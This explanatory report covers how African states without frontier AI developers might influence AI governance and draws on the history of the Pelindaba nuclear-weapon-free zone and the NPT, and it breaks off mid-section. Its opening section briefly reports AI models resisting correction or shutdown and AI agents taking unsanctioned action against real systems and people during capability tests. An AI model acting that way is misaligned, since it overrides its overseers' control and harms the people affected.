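# What African states can contribute to frontier AI governance without frontier labs

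## What can a state without a frontier AI developer hope to influence?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Such a model can write, program and plan across many kinds of work, and many products may run on a single one. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, are nearly all American or Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. To identify frontier developers, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, used the threshold in a 2025 Californian law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fell below this threshold on estimates as of 30 July 2026, and no African company is close to it.

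A non-developer state is one with no frontier AI developer under its jurisdiction. All 55 members of the African Union (AU) are non-developer states, as are most other countries. According to Schwab and colleagues, these states share the difficulty of governing models from foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax.

The worst dangers of frontier AI can reach states that have no frontier developer. A frontier model could help someone without laboratory training produce a biological weapon. It could find weaknesses in software and attack many systems at once. A model that acts with some independence may also resist correction or shutdown, which researchers call loss of control. Early signs of this have already appeared in testing. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned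 action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. Developers largely determine what a model can do when they train it, so a ministry in Lusaka or Dakar faces risks that depend on choices made in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

### How African states act together

The AU's highest body is the Assembly of heads of state and government, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, according to the AU's guide *The Assembly*. The Executive Council of ministers, one level below, settles much of the business in advance, and items on which the ministers agree can pass through the Assembly without discussion. The AU Commission, in Addis Ababa, is the secretariat. It drafts texts and convenes experts but can't legislate for member governments. The fifteen-member Peace and Security Council has exercised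 the Assembly's powers over conflict and security since 2004, and its founding protocol obliges all member states to accept and carry out its decisions. Of the AU's bodies, it comes closest to being able to give orders, but it spends most of its time on coups and wars.

The legal force of an African Union Assembly decision depends on its type. Under the AU's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, regulations apply in every member state, and directives bind members to an objective but let them choose the means. A state that ignores either risks sanctions, up to the loss of transport and communication links with other members. Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions are not binding. This classification comes from a text that predates the revised rules the heads of state adopted in February 2021 through the *Decision on the Draft Rules of Procedures of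 the Assembly*. AU treaties bind only the states that ratify them. The AU's 2024 AI strategy is neither a regulation nor a treaty, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) classes it as non-binding guidance.

The African Union's 55 member governments cannot always all take part in its decisions. Under its rules, the Union suspends a state whose government took power by unconstitutional means, and a state two years behind on its dues can lose its right to speak and vote.

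At the United Nations, every African Union (AU) member except the Sahrawi Republic, which is not a UN member, works through the African Group. The Group includes 54 of the UN's 193 member states. It tries to agree on a common negotiating position but cannot punish a government that votes against it. The AU has also had a permanent seat in the G20, a group of large economies, since September 2023. South Africa was already a member in its own right. G20 declarations need consensus and have no legal force, so the seat gives the AU little more than a chance to argue over the text.

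### What counts as leverage

Leverage here means the ability to change what another actor does, which is more than being present or consulted. Africans in the field also draw this distinction. The World Bank's *From the margins to the center*, an account of a meeting held beside a UN summit in September 2024, quotes a participant who said that inclusion "goes beyond simply being invited to join the conversation".

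African representation in international AI bodies is easy to find, but it does not always bring influence. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, note that eight of the forty members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI are African, slightly more than the continent's share of world population. However, the panel's advice does not bind developers. Schwab and colleagues report that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council of Europe's AI committee in 2025, after the committee's treaty on AI had opened for signature. No African state took part in negotiating that treaty.

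Some scholars use the word "leverage" more broadly. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that "swing states" in technology can turn the opacity of AI into bargaining power by offering transparent institutions where nobody can offer transparent models. But the paper stops short of a causal theory, so it is hard to tell whether such states would have leverage or only a seat in the discussions.

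Six forms of leverage seem open in principle to a state that builds no frontier models:

- Shaping agenda and wording: getting an issue or a phrase into a text that other states then have to work with.
- Votes and legitimacy: giving or withholding the numbers that a rule needs before anyone can call it worldwide.
- Refusing territory: barring an activity from one's own soil, and persuading outsiders to respect the bar.
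- Controlling an input: holding something that developers need, such as minerals, data, labour or sites for computing.
- Market access: setting conditions that a company must meet before it may sell or deploy a model.
- Supplying evidence: finding out things about how models behave that developers or regulators did not know, and act on.

Campaigners' favorite form of leverage is legitimacy. Encode Justice (2025), a youth campaign group, tells rich governments that including the global South would make AI agreements look fair and close loopholes that companies could exploit by relocating. Both points are reasonable, but they give countries in the global South leverage only if rich governments want a worldwide agreement.

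### Bystanders or not?

Much writing on AI governance treats states without frontier developers as bystanders, usually by leaving them out. The analyst Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that these states should concentrate on how people deploy AI and give up on constraining how companies develop it. He gives three reasons. First, the EU passed the leading law on general-purpose AI but has since repeatedly delayed implementing it, and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Second, international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic imperative. Third, rules that reached across borders used to work because few politicians were paying attention, and that is no longer true.

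Leicht is writing about countries richer than most in Africa. If a market of some 450 million fairly wealthy consumers struggles to discipline a frontier developer, Zambia's prospects on its own look poor. However, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a company may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to build a separate model for each market. Other governments have not gone nearly as far. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a developer to evaluate its model.

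The fullest reply to the bystander view came earlier, in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), a paper by researchers at the ILINA Program, a Kenyan AI safety group. Three of its four claims concern how companies build models, and the other comes from diplomatic history.

Abungu and colleagues argue that some countries in the global South could host the training of dangerous models. A government might own a large enough supercomputer (India's AIRAWAT ranked 75th in the world in 2023), or a foreign company might train a model in a local data centre. The host country could then require reports on large training runs, make operators check who their customers are, and send inspectors. The evidence that African countries could host such training is thin. Abungu and colleagues take ten megawatts as the minimum for a site that can train the most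 capable models, and suggest that Amazon's South African facility qualifies because a ten-megawatt solar farm serves it. But a solar farm's capacity is a poor guide to the size of the data centre that buys its power, and clusters for frontier training have since grown to hundreds of megawatts. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. Abungu and colleagues concede that companies have so far preferred to train close to home, and that American regulation is probably the main way to restrain them.

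African countries are most directly involved in frontier AI through labour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, and the developer uses those choices to adjust how the model behaves. Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, did labelling work for OpenAI, reportedly paying its Kenyan workers about 13 to 16 dollars a day. Abungu and colleagues propose higher minimum wages, compulsory psychological support and higher taxes on the industry, which would raise the cost of building very capable models. They admit that rich companies might simply pay, and that AI feedback might replace human feedback. Human feedback is also one of the main ways to make a model behave well, so taxing it might make models less safe instead of slowing progress. The work can also move to another country.

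The claim about open models concerns risks that might arise within a state's own borders. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone with modest hardware can retrain it. In 2023 a team built a chatbot called Vicuna by training one of Meta's models on 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4, acting as judge, scored it at 92 percent of ChatGPT's quality, but closer tests of such imitations found that they had picked up the style more than the knowledge. Abungu and colleagues want governments to require risk assessments from developers who retrain the most advanced models, and prior approval for the riskiest releases. These requirements are sensible for any state, but they give it little leverage over frontier developers because they apply only after those developers have published their weights. The paper names India and Singapore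 as candidates for such work. In the index it relies on, South Africa ranked 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last at 62nd.

The paper claims that countries of the global South have repeatedly changed international rules on matters where they looked weak. African states led one of these efforts. World Trade Organization rules required at least twenty years of patent protection, including on medicines, while HIV was ravaging South Africa and other countries. In 2001 the African Group and its allies asked for a special meeting on patents and access to medicine. The Doha declaration that November confirmed that governments could license cheap copies without the patent holder's consent, on grounds of their own choosing, and a decision in August 2003 let countries without adequate drug factories import them. The paper describes India's influence on the 2015 Paris climate agreement as a similar case.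 That agreement asks developed countries to lead in cutting emissions and only encourages the rest to follow.

These gains are real and make this the strongest of the four claims. But in both cases, poorer states won more freedom for themselves under a common rule. With frontier AI, they would need to make other countries' companies do something or stop doing it, which is harder to ask for.

Abungu and colleagues recognise that the same influence could also work against safety. If governments come to believe that very capable AI is their route out of poverty, they may support weaker international rules and looser labour and privacy law at home. Their priorities may differ in any case. Another participant at the meeting the World Bank described said that AI safety in Africa "may not foreground frontier models as much as in the West".

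The paper's main examples are India and Singapore. African states appear as hosts of a few data centres, a source of cheap labour and a voting bloc. The paper shows that states without a frontier AI developer can still be relevant, but it is unclear how much of its argument applies to Malawi.

### Why such states should care

A year later Cecil Abungu and a different team took up the question of motive. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, look at future systems that match or beat people at economically valuable tasks. This time "Global South" leaves out Singapore and China. They give six reasons for concern:

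- Companies could automate the office and factory work that poorer countries now win by being cheap.
- Cheaper autonomous weapons could worsen wars in places that already have many; Africa had more than fifty conflicts between non-state groups in 2017 alone.
- Rulers could watch and repress their citizens with machines that never refuse an order, in countries where courts and data-protection law are often weak.
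- Persuasive systems could manipulate people who trust technology more and have had less schooling.
- Models that learn mostly from Western text and Western judgements could push other cultures further to the margins.
- A system whose goals diverge from human values could kill very large numbers of people, wherever its developer happens to be.

The evidence is uneven. The job losses and surveillance follow from things already happening, and the paper cites reports of AI-assisted monitoring of journalists and politicians in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The argument about manipulation relies on surveys of trust in AI, and the most detailed result quoted names only one African country, South Africa. The danger of mass death differs because it threatens countries outside Africa just as much. The paper adds that such deaths would be unjust, because people in the global South would be dying from a technology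 that others built and mainly profited from.

Abungu and colleagues explain why governments should act early better than they explain how. They argue that domestic rules will not do much, because users can get round a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres that run the models may be abroad. As of December 2024, they knew of no regulator in the global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. They therefore urge governments to engage while developers are still building highly capable AI, by appointing expert groups specifically on it, writing its risks into national and regional policy, and forming coalitions to press the companies and their home governments. They do not say what such a coalition could offer or withhold if the companies ignored it.

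## How did Africa become a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and whom does the treaty bind?

African governments began to resist nuclear weapons around 1960, though only one African state would ever possess them. Their main legal achievement is the Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes the continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone, meaning a region whose states ban nuclear weapons from their territory. The treaty came into force on 15 July 2009, 45 years after African leaders first promised one. It binds the African states that joined it much more tightly than it binds the countries that own nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States also say it doesn't cover an American base on one of the islands on the treaty's map.

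### French tests and the Cairo declaration

France announced in July 1959 that it would test nuclear weapons in the Sahara, in what was then French Algeria. Protests started before the first explosion. Stott (2024), in *The African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty*, describes rallies in Tunisia, Libya and Morocco, fasts outside French missions in Accra and Lagos, and the arrest of 500 African students in Paris. In December 1959 campaigners including the American civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin tried to reach the test site at Reggane, with support from Ghana's government. France exploded its first device in February 1960. Two months later a conference of African states in Accra, where Ghana's leader Kwame Nkrumah spoke, called the tests "the new form of colonialism".

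In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution from fourteen African states that asked every UN member not to test, store or transport nuclear weapons in Africa. The resolution was not binding, and France kept testing. Between 1960 and 1966 it set off four nuclear devices in the atmosphere near Reggane and thirteen underground in the Hoggar mountains. Algeria won its independence in 1962, but the peace terms let France use the sites for several more years. France then moved its tests to Polynesia.

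The heads of state of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), the AU's predecessor, met in Cairo from 17 to 21 July 1964, a year after the OAU was founded. According to the preamble of the later treaty, published by the legal archive AfricanLII, they declared that they were ready to promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, in an agreement "to be concluded under United Nations auspices". The declaration was not legally binding and covered only African states' own conduct. The UN endorsed the idea in 1965, and the United States supported it from then on.

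### South Africa's bombs

Very little happened for the next 27 years, mainly because of South Africa. Its apartheid government was not a member of the OAU, and other African states suspected, correctly, that it was building nuclear weapons. A zone without South Africa would have excluded the only African state with the bomb, but including it would have required negotiating with a government that the OAU was trying to isolate and bring down.

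South Africa itself removed the obstacle to a nuclear-weapon-free zone by dismantling its six nuclear devices under President F.W. de Klerk. In 1991 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars every other party from having nuclear weapons. De Klerk told the public about the devices only in March 1993, after they had been dismantled.

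Drafting of the African treaty was under way by then. *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (ANWFZ) Treaty (Pelindaba Treaty)*, a reference page from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), dates the first meeting of a joint OAU and UN expert group to April 1991, in Addis Ababa. The group met again in Lomé, Harare, Windhoek and Addis Ababa, and produced its first complete draft in 1994.

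The experts still had to get used to working with South Africans. By luck, a non-proliferation programme co-founded by a University of Southampton professor had already scheduled a meeting in Harare for the first days of April 1993, about a week after de Klerk's announcement. The programme invited Waldo Stumpf, the head of South Africa's atomic energy body. At the meeting, Stumpf told the OAU and UN experts and representatives of two South African liberation movements that his country accepted an African nuclear-weapon-free zone in principle.

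Accounts differ on how much of the text South Africa then helped to write. The U.S. Senate's *Protocols I and II to the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* (2011), which includes a State Department analysis, says South Africa participated fully in the drafting group. Stott says it participated fully only in the last meeting, from 29 May to 2 June 1995. That meeting began in Johannesburg and finished at Pelindaba, the nuclear site where South Africa had built its first device.

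African heads of state approved the treaty's text on 23 June 1995, and 47 of the continent's 53 states signed it in Cairo on 11 April 1996.

### Thirteen years to find 28 ratifications

The treaty needed 28 ratifications to take effect. By May 2007 it had 22, and Stott writes that it had dropped off the AU's agenda. The AU's secretariat had no apparent plan to revive it, and the UN's disarmament office for Africa had no programme on it.

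In 2007 the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research institute, began using Norwegian money to lobby governments to ratify the treaty. The World Council of Churches sent a delegation to Burundi in March 2009, and Burundi deposited the 28th ratification on 15 July. Stott co-led the institute's project, so this is partly a campaigner's account of a successful campaign, but the dates are consistent with it. Four states joined in the four years from 2003 to 2006, and seven joined between June 2007 and the end of 2009.

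Ratification was slow because many governments were dealing with civil wars and poverty, and saw nuclear weapons as a problem of the rich North. Some ministries were short of staff and already had many treaties to report on. Uranium producers worried about losing customers. Egypt hosted both the 1964 declaration and the 1996 signing, but it won't ratify until its concerns about Israel's nuclear weapons and Iran's intentions are met.

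The United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba* page lists 43 parties. Stott counts 44 by including the Sahrawi Republic, which is in the AU but not the UN. Ten governments, including Egypt, Sudan, Uganda and Somalia, have signed but not ratified, and South Sudan hasn't signed. About a fifth of the AU's members are still not parties, thirty years after the treaty opened for signature.

### What the treaty asks of its African parties

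Article 3, the treaty's central ban, forbids parties to research, develop, make, stockpile, acquire, possess or control a nuclear explosive device "by any means anywhere", or to seek or give help with any of this. The ban covers unassembled devices and "peaceful" nuclear explosives, and it applies to a party's conduct outside Africa as well as inside. According to the U.S. Senate document, the explicit ban on research is new. Article 5 bans testing.

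Article 4 requires each party to prohibit the stationing of nuclear devices on its territory, including its territorial sea and airspace. Stationing includes storage, installation, deployment, and transport on land or inland waters. But the article lets each party decide whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit its ports and airfields or pass through its territory. According to the State Department's analysis, a party could therefore admit an American warship whose captain neither confirms nor denies carrying nuclear weapons, and no other party would have grounds to object. The analysis also recommended a formal statement that "stationing" does not include temporarily unloading a nuclear weapon or moving it from one vessel to another.

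The drafters wrote Article 6 with South Africa in mind. A party must declare any capability to make nuclear devices, destroy devices it made before the treaty took effect, and destroy the factories or convert them to peaceful use. It must also let inspectors verify the work. No earlier zone had included a former nuclear-armed state, and the treaties for Latin America and the South Pacific have no such article.

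Article 7 requires parties to follow the Bamako Convention, an African treaty against importing hazardous waste, or at least use it as a guide. It also bars them from helping anyone dump radioactive material in the zone.

Article 11 bars parties from attacking nuclear installations in the zone or helping others to do so. In *Africa's disarmament experience holds lessons for a stalled nuclear debate*, Möser highlights that the NPT has no such rule, and points to the fighting around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. The rule is a good one, but it binds only African parties. None of the protocols for outside powers repeats it, so an outside power that bombed the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town would not break any commitment it had made under Pelindaba.

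Article 9 requires each party to have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The agreement covers all of a country's nuclear material, so inspectors can check that none of it goes into weapons. When the State Department reviewed the 29 parties of the time, 22 had such an agreement in force. Article 9 also forbids parties to sell uranium or specialised nuclear equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state that lacks comprehensive safeguards. This rule is stricter than the NPT and has affected at least one African exporter.

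### The African Commission on Nuclear Energy

The treaty sets up the African Commission on Nuclear Energy (AFCONE) to oversee compliance. AFCONE has twelve member states, elected for three years, and a bureau of a chairman, a vice-chairman and an executive secretary. Every party must send it an annual report on its nuclear activities.

A party that suspects another of cheating must first complain to it directly and allow 30 days for an answer. It can then go to AFCONE, which gives the accused party another 45 days to explain. If AFCONE still thinks the complaint has substance, it can ask the IAEA to inspect, and the accused party must give the inspectors full access. After a finding of breach, the treaty's parties meet and may make recommendations, and the AU may refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose the strongest penalty, but any of the five nuclear-weapon states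 can veto it.

AFCONE has had little money for this work. *The African Commission on Nuclear Energy convenes its second meeting*, from the African Union, reports that the commissioners agreed on a budget of about 800,000 dollars a year for 2012 to 2014. That would have been roughly 22,000 dollars a year for each of the 36 parties at the time if they had split it equally. The Commission also has to pay for any inspection it requests.

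South Africa won the right to host the headquarters in November 2010, but two years later the secretariat was still working from the AU's offices in Addis Ababa. It is now in Pretoria. In January 2024, 29 states attended a conference of the parties to discuss the Commission's governance. The parties met again that October and noted "with concern" events that had harmed the secretariat's operations, according to DIRCO's *South Africa welcomes the convening of the Sixth Conference of States Parties* (2024), a statement from South Africa's foreign ministry. The statement does not specify the events.

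In *Reimagining the Pelindaba Treaty* (2025), the South African nuclear lawyer Moyeni says that shortages of money and technical skill limit AFCONE's ability to check compliance across the continent. Moyeni also wants AFCONE to expand its work by training regulators, drafting model laws and running a development fund. The priorities that the treaty's parties adopted in 2018 already lean this way, with waste, safety, safeguards and peaceful uses of nuclear technology at the top. Most members probably want AFCONE to focus on these areas. In practice the IAEA does the inspecting, as it would under the NPT even without the Pelindaba Treaty.

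### What the nuclear powers promised

Only African states can join the treaty, but some other states can join its protocols, which are separate agreements attached to it. Parties to Protocol I promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any party to the treaty. Parties to Protocol II promise not to carry out nuclear tests in the zone or help anyone else to. Both are open to the five nuclear-weapon states. Protocol III is open to France and Spain, which govern territory inside the zone, and commits those that join to apply the treaty's main rules there. Parties to any of the protocols also promise not to contribute to violations of the treaty.

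The dates below are NTI's.

| State | Protocol I (no use or threat) | Protocol II (no testing) | Protocol III (territories in the zone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Signed 1996, ratified 1996 | Signed 1996, ratified 1996 | Not eligible |
| France | Signed 1996, ratified 1997 | Signed 1996, ratified 1997 | Signed 1996, ratified 1997 |
| United Kingdom | Signed 1996, ratified 2001 | Signed 1996, ratified 2001 | Not eligible |
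| Russia | Signed 1996, ratified 2011 | Signed 1996, ratified 2011 | Not eligible |
| United States | Signed 1996, not ratified | Signed 1996, not ratified | Not eligible |
| Spain | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not signed |

Four of the five nuclear-weapon states have legally promised not to attack Pelindaba's parties with nuclear weapons. This is a legal gain, because a government that breaks a ratified promise faces worse consequences than one that ignores a General Assembly resolution. But the promise has gaps. It protects only parties to the treaty, so Egypt, Sudan and the other states that never ratified are not covered. Russia, in a letter of November 1996 that Stott quotes, kept the right to use nuclear weapons against a party that, in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state, attacks Russia or its allies. On the day the United States signed, a White House official said that the treaty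 "will not limit options available to the United States" if a party attacked it with weapons of mass destruction.

President Obama sent Pelindaba's first two protocols to the Senate on 2 May 2011, but the Senate has never consented to them. According to the U.S. Senate document that made the case for ratification, joining would require "no changes in U.S. law, policy, or practice". The treaty passed all seven of the State Department's tests for a nuclear-weapon-free zone, two of which protect the movement of ships and aircraft. According to the same document, the United States had played an active role in shaping the final text. African states got the promise they asked for partly because the treaty, written with American help, required no change from the United States.

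Protocol II was cheap for everyone. None of the five had exploded a nuclear device in Africa since France stopped in 1966.

France made the most concrete concession by joining Protocol III. It accepted the ban on stationing nuclear weapons in Réunion and Mayotte, its islands in the Indian Ocean, although nothing suggests that it wanted to keep any there. Spain has refused to join because it regards the Canary Islands and the North African cities of Ceuta and Melilla as ordinary parts of Spain. The NPT already forbids it to own nuclear weapons, so Spain's refusal matters mostly for weapons that an ally might want to store in those territories.

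Some African officials and experts would like to reopen the conditions that outside states attached to their ratifications. *The Treaty of Pelindaba and the Role of African Organizations* (Tsiane 2021) reports on a workshop on the treaty in Accra in March 2020, attended by about thirty officials and experts from 16 African countries. Participants suggested a regular review, which could take up these conditions and missing ratifications.

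### Diego Garcia

The hardest case for the treaty is Diego Garcia, the largest island of the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. Britain split the archipelago from its colony Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, and evicted up to 2,000 people so that the United States could build a base. About 2,500 personnel, most of them American, work there now. ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026) reports that the United States sent several B-2 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, to the island in 2025 during its air campaign in Yemen. It is not publicly known whether the United States has kept nuclear weapons there since the zone took effect, and Britain's policy is neither to confirm nor to deny where such weapons are.

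Mauritius fought to include the Chagos islands in the zone. The OAU had backed Mauritius's claim to Diego Garcia in 1980, and the treaty covers all islands that OAU resolutions treat as African. During the drafting, Britain and France submitted their own proposal, which UNIDIR's *The Treaty of Pelindaba on the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* (2023) reprints along with a letter from Mauritius's minister of external affairs. As a compromise, the treaty's map shows the Chagos inside a broken line, with a note that they appear "without prejudice to the question of sovereignty".

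That note let both sides sign, but it also gave Britain and the United States a basis for arguing that the treaty doesn't restrict them on Diego Garcia. They argued that Article 4 binds each party on its own territory, and that Britain, which controls the island, can't be a party because it isn't an African state. Protocol III covers outside powers with territory in the zone, but it is open only to France and Spain. When Britain ratified Protocols I and II, it declared that it accepted no obligations under them for the islands. The United States concluded that neither the treaty nor Protocol III applies to anything its forces do on Diego Garcia.

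Russia then used the same gap to limit its own commitment. In its 1996 letter, Russia said the islands cannot count as nuclear-weapon-free while a nuclear state has a base there, so its promise not to use nuclear weapons doesn't extend to them. Mauritius got the islands onto the map by claiming them for the zone, but no outside power has accepted that the zone's rules apply there.

Mauritian campaigners have tried to get inspectors in. The left-wing party Lalit pressed the government on it in 2009. In 2010 the foreign minister called for a nuclear inspection, and Cassam Uteem, a former president, wrote an open letter to AFCONE. In 2016 a conference of 160 people, including exiled islanders, sent AFCONE another request. The treaty gives AFCONE very little basis to act, because the complaints procedure covers only African parties and parties to Protocol III. France is therefore the only outside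 state an African government can formally accuse.

Coaker (2026), a letter from a British defence minister to a member of the House of Lords, wrongly describes the treaty's complaints procedure as covering Protocol II, which Britain has joined. The letter offers as reassurance that neither Britain nor Mauritius has received a complaint, but under the treaty's wording nobody could have brought one against Britain.

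#### Where the Chagos agreement stands

In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed the treaty Coaker was writing about, which could change the legal position because it would give Mauritius sovereignty over the whole archipelago. Britain would lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, paying at least 120 million pounds a year, and the American base would stay.

Mauritius is a party to Pelindaba, so the island would belong to a state that has promised to prohibit the stationing of nuclear weapons. If Mauritius allowed them to be stationed there, it would arguably be in breach, and Britain has promised, in the protocols it joined, not to contribute to a breach. Article 4 would still let Mauritius admit a nuclear-armed submarine or bomber for a short visit, so the argument would be about storage and basing.

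Coaker says both governments are satisfied that the agreement fits their existing obligations. His letter cites a clause under which the agreement doesn't subject either country to a treaty that it hasn't joined or that doesn't apply to the islands. The clause plainly helps Britain, but it is harder to see how it releases Mauritius, which has joined Pelindaba, unless that treaty still wouldn't apply to the islands after they became Mauritian. He adds that Mauritius could raise concerns in a joint commission and then with the British prime minister, but that this could not affect British or American operational decisions.

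For now all this is hypothetical, because the agreement has stalled:

- In January 2026 President Trump, who had earlier backed it, called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" during a quarrel with European leaders over Greenland. In the same month the Conservatives argued in the House of Lords that ratification would breach a 1966 agreement between Britain and the United States. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argued that they had misread the 1966 text, but the government delayed its bill.
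- On 14 April Coaker told the Lords that the bill would not pass in that session and that the agreement could not go ahead without American support. Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026), the official record, also has him denying that Britain was "binning" it. The bill lapsed in May.
- On 23 September Britain's new defence secretary, Wes Streeting, repeated that Britain needed American backing.
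- In early November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to "recast the arrangement", and mentioned an American deal with Denmark over Greenland as a possible model. According to Anadolu Agency's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026), he and the Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year.

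In a statement quoted in Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation*, Mauritius insists that any talks on the base "must have Mauritius at the table" and start from its sovereignty. It has strong legal support, since the International Court of Justice and the UN have both urged Britain to hand over the islands. That support got Mauritius a signed agreement, but it still doesn't have the islands. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) argues that by offering the 99-year lease, Mauritius made its sovereignty depend on the shifting priorities of great powers. That seems right, though Britain would hardly have signed without the lease.

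### How much did the zone cause?

Möser writes that the treaty "has held firmly" since 2009. No party has built a nuclear weapon, and no nuclear power has tested one in Africa. But that may be because none of them wanted to, rather than because the treaty stopped them.

South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT before there was a draft of Pelindaba to sign. By then Cuban troops had left Angola, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and de Klerk's government wanted to end South Africa's isolation. African states had worked for decades to create that isolation, so they can claim some credit for de Klerk's decision, but almost entirely for their long campaign against apartheid rather than for the plan for a zone. Libya also gave up its secret weapons programme, in 2003, before it ratified Pelindaba in 2005.

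The obstacle specific to Africa was a nuclear-armed apartheid state. Cold War rivalry alone can't explain the 27-year delay, because Latin America agreed on its nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967 and the South Pacific in 1985, both while the superpowers were still rivals. The end of the Cold War did affect how the outside powers behaved. The U.S. Senate document lists it, along with the break-up of the Soviet Union, deep cuts in nuclear arsenals and the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995, among the conditions that made the protocols "advantageous to the United States". OAU ministers also resolved in 1991 and again in 1992 that the international situation had become favourable to carrying out the Cairo declaration.

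The 1964 declaration probably saved time, because the experts were meeting within months of the opening and didn't have to argue about whether Africa wanted a zone. The zone also gave South Africa a way back into African diplomacy, through a treaty that put its disarmament under inspection by its neighbours as well as the IAEA. It also made it harder for governments to reverse course. A future South African government that wanted the bomb would have to withdraw from Pelindaba as well as from the NPT and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which South Africa ratified in 2019. A government elsewhere that wanted to let a nuclear power store weapons on its territory would have to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal and explain its reasons to its neighbours. Nobody has tested these barriers yet, so their strength is unknown.

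In one case, the treaty visibly restricted a nuclear-armed state's access to African uranium. India has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, so it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under Pelindaba's export rule, and it lacks the comprehensive safeguards the rule requires. In 2016 India reportedly asked Namibia to "relax its commitment" to Pelindaba. Namibia's government was the first to object publicly to the restriction. President Hage Geingob complained that the treaty stopped Namibia from selling its uranium, and compared the situation to "nuclear apartheid". India had already had a narrower safeguards agreement with the IAEA in force since 2009. Stott asks whether that agreement satisfies the rule but doesn't answer the question.

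## What did African states change in the worldwide nuclear treaties?

Besides the Treaty of Pelindaba, which sets rules for Africa, African governments have tried to shape two nuclear treaties meant for every country. In 1995 South Africa changed the terms on which governments made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permanent. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the NPT, and they made new promises that year but later neglected many of them. In 2017 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), with about a third of the votes coming from Africa. The nuclear powers have opposed the TPNW from the start, and no nuclear-armed state belongs to it.

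### The 1995 deadline

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament. But Article VI sets no timetable, and by the 1990s many governments thought the five had done far too little.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to meet in 1995, 25 years after it took effect, and decide by majority whether it would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The nuclear-weapon states therefore needed about ninety votes from other members. The United States, Russia and their allies wanted a permanent treaty. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, preferred fixed periods, which would give them regular chances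 to demand progress on disarmament.

South Africa's delegation included the diplomats Peter Goosen and Jean du Preez. Du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, describes a chart on which Goosen set out five options for his political masters:

- The treaty becomes permanent, with no further vote.
- It continues for one fixed period and then ends.
- It continues in fixed periods that renew automatically unless members vote to stop.
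- It continues in fixed periods, and members must vote to start each new one.
- It continues in fixed periods with conditions, such as progress on disarmament, that members set and check at each review conference.

If members deadlocked, the treaty would survive under automatic renewal but lapse under renewal by vote. Renewal by vote therefore gave the non-nuclear states a stronger threat, but also a greater risk of losing the treaty.

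### South Africa changes course

South Africa had been in the NPT for less than four years and had never attended a review conference. Goosen's office had five officials, and he later called himself and his colleagues "complete babes in the wood". *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) traces what those officials did, using archives in Pretoria, Berlin and Washington and interviews with many of the people involved.

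At first the South African officials wanted the treaty extended for fixed periods, each renewed by vote. The Nigerian chairman of a preparatory meeting had asked South Africa for a legal analysis of the options, and the paper it presented in January 1995 favoured this option among the fixed-period schemes. An internal memorandum suggested periods of 15 years, as a compromise between the five years that the officials expected most countries to want and the 25 that Washington would treat as a minimum. South Africa would keep its preference quiet so that it could act as a broker, and Goosen instructed that the position "should be deduced, not openly stated".

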